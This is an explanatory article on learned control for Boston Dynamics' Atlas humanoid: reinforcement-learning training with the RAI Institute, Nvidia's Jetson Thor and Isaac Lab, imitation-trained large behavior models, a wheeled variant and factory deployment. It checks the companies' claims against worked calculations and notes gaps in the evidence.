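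## Learned movement on Atlas and what Nvidia supplies

In early 2025, Boston Dynamics announced two partnerships to develop learned control for Atlas, both with organisations that had helped build the RL Researcher Kit for Spot. On 5 February, the company and the RAI Institute said they had begun work on a shared RL training pipeline for the electric Atlas. They wanted the robot to move with agility outside simulation, open doors or pull levers as it moved, and use its whole body to handle heavy objects.

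Whole-body handling is difficult for a planner such as MPC because every contact changes the forces on the robot. If ten places on its arms, chest and thighs can each touch the object or not, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations at every step of the plan. Engineers therefore usually choose the sequence of contacts in advance. In RL, the simulator computes contacts as they happen, and the policy learns which ones help.

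The Nvidia announcement came on 18 March 2025. According to Boston Dynamics' release, its developers and research partners were already using Isaac Lab to train policies for walking and handling objects. The company was also building Jetson Thor, Nvidia's newer robot computer, into Atlas. The two companies were still working to define the planned safety and security architectures and pipelines for learning and computer vision.

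Aaron Saunders, the chief technology officer, called the early results "exciting", but the release contains no speeds, success rates or comparisons with earlier controllers. It is good evidence of which tools Boston Dynamics had adopted, but not of how well Atlas moved with them.

### Jetson Thor's job on the robot

Jetson Thor runs large multimodal models, which take in several kinds of input, such as camera images and written instructions. Boston Dynamics says these models work with its whole-body and manipulation controllers, so Thor adds a layer of decision-making to the existing software that moves the robot.

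Nvidia's walking policy for Spot, with roughly 190,000 parameters, didn't need such a powerful computer. A model that Atlas has used to sort parts has 450 million parameters, about 2,400 times as many, and also processes images. A robot that runs large models on board doesn't have to wait for a server to reply over a wireless link.

Nvidia's comparison of its developer kits gives these figures:

| | Jetson AGX Orin | Jetson AGX Thor |
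|---|---|---|
| Computing power (trillion operations per second) | 275 | 2,070 |
| Memory | 64 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory speed | 204.8 GB/s | 273 GB/s |
| Power draw | 15–60 W | 40–130 W |

Nvidia advertises Thor as 7.5 times as powerful as Orin, but this compares Thor's speed on 4-bit numbers with Orin's speed on 8-bit numbers, which are more precise and take more work. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) gives Thor's 8-bit speed as 1,035 trillion operations per second, or about 3.8 times Orin's.

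Most of the measured gains are smaller still. Of the eleven models in Nvidia's own benchmarks, only two large language models beat that figure, running 4.7 and 4.9 times as fast on Thor. Two versions of GR00T, Nvidia's model for turning images and instructions into robot actions, ran 2.5 and 2.7 times as fast. A smaller language model, Llama 3.1 8B, ran only 1.34 times as fast. That almost exactly matches the difference in memory speed, probably because the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's numbers from memory.

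Thor can also divide its graphics processor into isolated parts. Engineers can reserve one part for a program that has to respond on time, so a large model running alongside it can't use that capacity.

Boston Dynamics' rivals can buy the same computer, Thor, which Nvidia put on sale in August 2025 at $2,999 per module for orders of 1,000. According to Nvidia's launch announcement, Agility Robotics, which makes the warehouse humanoid Digit, planned to use Thor in its sixth-generation robot.

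The production version of Atlas, which Boston Dynamics unveiled on 5 January 2026, probably carries Thor, but the companies' announcements don't confirm this. Boston Dynamics didn't name the onboard computer in its January 2026 release. In its own release on 5 January, Nvidia listed Boston Dynamics among companies with new robots built on Nvidia technology, but said Boston Dynamics had integrated Thor into its "existing" humanoid, which could mean the prototype. The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors* reported only that the new robot "uses Nvidia chips".

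The most direct statement of what Nvidia supplies for Atlas is second-hand. *NVIDIA releases new physical AI models, plus autonomous vehicle tools* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) quotes Nvidia's Rev Lebaredian as saying that Boston Dynamics was launching "a new Atlas humanoid running on Jetson Thor" and had trained it in Isaac Lab-Arena. Nvidia released Isaac Lab-Arena the same day and describes it as a tool for evaluating policies, so the remark about training may have been loosely worded.

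### Running, lifting and rolling

Boston Dynamics released the first video from its partnership with the RAI Institute about a month after announcing the partnership. In the video, Atlas ran, crawled, turned a cartwheel and tried some breakdancing. Popular Science's *Humanoid robots are breakdancing, with mixed results* said that the robot's leg sweeps and rolls "could use some work". Boston Dynamics says it developed the policies for these movements using reinforcement learning, with human motion capture and animation as references.

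A reference gives the policy a movement to copy. In training, the robot earns more reward the closer it stays to the reference. A common formula for one joint is:

r = exp(−(e/σ)²)

Here e is the difference between the joint's angle and the reference angle, and σ sets how strict the comparison is. With σ at 0.2 radians, an error of 0.1 radians gives 0.78 of the maximum reward, and an error of 0.4 radians gives only 0.02. The policy still has to learn to produce the movement without falling, but a person or an animator has already decided what the movement should look like.

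In early 2026, Boston Dynamics used the research version of Atlas for a final acrobatics video, again with help from the RAI Institute. The company presented it as a last test of the robot's full-body control and mobility before it shifted its focus to the production model.

*Training a Humanoid Robot for Hard Work*, by Boston Dynamics engineers Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi, describes how Atlas learned to squat, lift a small fridge and carry it across a room. Robotics 24/7 covered their account in May 2026 in *Behind the scenes of how Boston Dynamics trains the Atlas humanoid robot*.

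The engineers began with a simple animation. They rewarded the simulated robot for following it and for keeping the fridge steady in its grippers. During training, they also pushed and pulled on the robot and the fridge. Atlas practised for millions of simulated hours with different fridge weights, floor friction and motor strengths. It adapts to the fridge by sensing the load through its body, and doesn't rely on cameras to guide the lift.

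A rough calculation shows why it has to adapt. Atlas weighs 90 kg. If the centre of a fridge weighing m kg is 0.4 metres in front of the robot's own centre of mass, holding it moves their combined centre of mass forward by:

shift = 0.4m / (90 + m) metres

The policy trained with loads of 50 to 70 lb (23 to 32 kg), for which the shift is about 8 to 10 cm. The robot has to lean back by a similar amount to stay balanced. The real Atlas then moved a fridge weighing more than 100 lb (45 kg), for which the shift is over 13 cm. The fridge's contents were uneven and could slide about. Because the fridge was heavier than any load in training, this is good evidence that the policy was responding to it and not just replaying the animation.

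Rodriguez and colleagues say Atlas soon performed the move "very consistently", but don't give the number of attempts or failures. They describe a single policy controlling the behaviour and don't mention MPC beneath it, so the policy may well be end-to-end.

They also say that movements which look good in simulation generally look good on the robot, partly because Atlas's body has only two types of actuator, both rotary, which are easier to simulate accurately. This is plausible, since the RAI Institute had to correct its simulation of Spot's joints before the robot could run at full speed.

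On 9 November 2026, Boston Dynamics released a video of Atlas with wheels in place of its feet. Andy Wu, a controls engineer, mounted scooter rims on the robot's ankle actuators. Wu modelled each wheel in the simulator as an ankle that could spin continuously, then trained the movements there.

The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026) reported that Atlas landed the jump on its first attempt. The policy also learned to roll during a sideways dash, which surprised Wu. With a purely model-based controller, engineers would have had to add the wheels to its model and decide when to roll and when to step. Boston Dynamics describes the wheeled robot as a research platform and doesn't plan to sell it.

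The wheeled Atlas combines "classical model-based motor control" with whole-body RL, according to a Robot Report article quoted at length in Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics Adds Wheels to Atlas Humanoid* (2026). Classical control provides basic stability, and RL lets the robot react to changes. This could be a hybrid controller like Spot's or a learned policy with a simpler feedback system underneath, but the quoted passage isn't detailed enough to tell which. The article concludes that the combination is more agile than either method alone. Boston Dynamics would have to run all three controllers on the same movements to test that, and the quoted passage doesn't describe such a test.

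These videos show that Atlas can perform each movement at least once, which is an achievement for movements this difficult. Because the company chooses which footage to release, viewers can't tell from the videos how often Atlas succeeds. If a jump works one time in five, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

A success on the first attempt is better evidence, since it means no earlier takes of that jump failed. But a policy that works only half the time still has a 50% chance of succeeding on its first attempt. To be 95% confident that a jump works at least 95% of the time, engineers would need about 59 successes in a row.

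### Learning to handle objects from people

Atlas learns much of its object handling by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. In August 2025, Boston Dynamics and the Toyota Research Institute, the carmaker's research organisation, showed Atlas sorting parts of Spot robots using a large behavior model, which learns mainly by imitating people. Atlas folded Spot's legs and put them on a shelf, placed face plates in a bin, and moved the remaining parts to a truck.

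Imitation is attractive when a task is easy to show but hard to simulate or score. To train a robot to spread a tablecloth using RL, engineers would need a simulator that reproduces how cloth folds and a reward function for a neat result. With imitation, they need a person who can guide the robot through the task.

Boston Dynamics' *Large Behavior Models Atlas Find New Footing* describes how the team collected its demonstrations. An operator wears a virtual-reality headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras, along with trackers on the chest and feet. Atlas copies the operator's hand movements and steps, while an MPC system keeps it balanced and stops its limbs from colliding, so the operator doesn't have to control every joint.

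The model takes camera images, readings from the robot's body and a written instruction. It returns positions for the hands, feet and torso, along with the angles of the gripper joints and the neck. The team trained it using a method called flow matching, which teaches a network to turn random numbers into plausible actions. In its basic form, training takes a demonstrated action d and a random value z, and blends them:

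b = (1 − k)z + kd

The blend goes from pure noise when k is 0 to the demonstrated action when k is 1. Given b, k and what the robot currently senses, the network has to predict the direction from the noise to the action, d − z. Training reduces the average squared error of its prediction, v:

loss = E[ (v − (d − z))² ]

For example, if the demonstrated hand position is 10 cm to the right and the random value is 2 cm, the halfway blend is 6 cm and the correct direction is 8 cm to the right. On the robot, the model starts from new random numbers and follows its predictions in small steps until it reaches an action.

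This matters when people do the same task in different ways. Suppose half the operators reach 10 cm to the left of a box and half reach 10 cm to the right. A network that predicted the average would send the hand into the box. Flow matching can produce either of the two good movements, depending on its random starting values.

The model predicts 48 actions at a time, covering 1.6 seconds. The robot usually carries out the first 24, and then the model predicts again from new images. MPC also replans before finishing its plan, but it chooses actions by predicting their physical effects, while the behavior model produces actions like those in its demonstrations.

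The model directs both the arms and the legs, whereas earlier humanoids usually had separate systems for walking and handling. Toyota Research Institute (2025) describes this as "direct control of the entire robot", but the model doesn't set every joint. It sends commands through the same interface as the human operator, and Boston Dynamics built that system on MPC. The model therefore appears to set where the hands, feet and torso should go, while the movement controller calculates how to get them there without the robot falling.

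Atlas needs that second layer, the movement controller, because balance errors grow too quickly to wait 0.8 seconds for the behavior model's next prediction. A simple model of the robot is an upside-down pendulum with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor. If it starts 1 cm off balance and nothing corrects it, it will be about 7 cm off balance after 0.8 seconds.

The team could still change the robot's behaviour without rewriting either layer. Early versions of the model couldn't cope when a part fell on the floor or a bin lid closed, so operators demonstrated how to recover and the team retrained it. Atlas could also carry out some tasks 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the operators had demonstrated them, with little effect on performance. The post describes a test suite and dozens of tasks but gives no success rates.

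The two ways of learning may become harder to separate, since the researchers say their next steps include using RL to improve models that work from images and language.

### Taking Atlas into factories

In *Atlas Evolution From Research Robot to Industrial Humanoid*, Boston Dynamics says it developed the behaviours of the product version of Atlas using RL in simulation and demonstrations from human operators. The robot's first application is part sequencing, arranging car parts in the order an assembly line needs them.

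In autumn 2025, Boston Dynamics tested a research model of Atlas at Hyundai's plant in Georgia. The Decoder reported that the robot sorted roof racks there on its own. Boston Dynamics called this the robot's first deployment and invited the television programme 60 Minutes to watch. CBS News' *Boston Dynamics' AI-powered humanoid robot is learning to work in a factory* described Atlas as still learning the job. The first public stage demonstration, in January 2026, is weaker evidence of autonomy because a person was operating the prototype remotely, according to The Robot Report.

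At the same event, Boston Dynamics announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to put DeepMind's foundation models into Atlas. These are large networks that developers can adapt to many tasks. Boston Dynamics planned to send fleets of Atlas robots to DeepMind and to Hyundai's robot training centre during 2026, and to add other customers in early 2027. According to TechRadar's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid robot is now a product*, the robot is due in factories in 2028.

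The DeepMind agreement also clarifies Nvidia's role. Boston Dynamics calls itself an early adopter of Nvidia's GR00T platform, but the platform includes simulation software and an onboard computer as well as robot models. Nvidia supplies tools for training Atlas and a computer for running what it learns. The large models that choose the robot's actions can come from elsewhere, as they did in the work with Toyota.

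The January announcement describes Atlas as working at a "consistent, reliable pace" but gives no failure rate. The failure rate would matter a great deal to a factory. A robot handling one part a minute for 16 hours a day would handle 960 parts. At a 99% success rate, it would fail on about ten of them each day and might need a person's help each time. At 99.9%, it would fail on about one.

Factories will also need evidence about functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system responding correctly to hazards and faults. In January 2026, Boston Dynamics listed human detection and "fenceless guarding" among the product's features. Fenceless guarding generally means protecting people near a robot with sensors instead of a physical barrier. The company didn't say how its version works or whether it came from the safety architecture it had planned to define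 with Nvidia.

Stopping safely is harder for Atlas than for a robot arm bolted to the floor. An arm can usually cut its motor power and lock its brakes, but a humanoid that loses power mid-step may fall on someone. If one actuator fails, the controller has to keep the robot balanced with the joints that still work, or bring it down safely. After the wheeled experiment, Wu said the next question was how the policy would respond to failed actuators.
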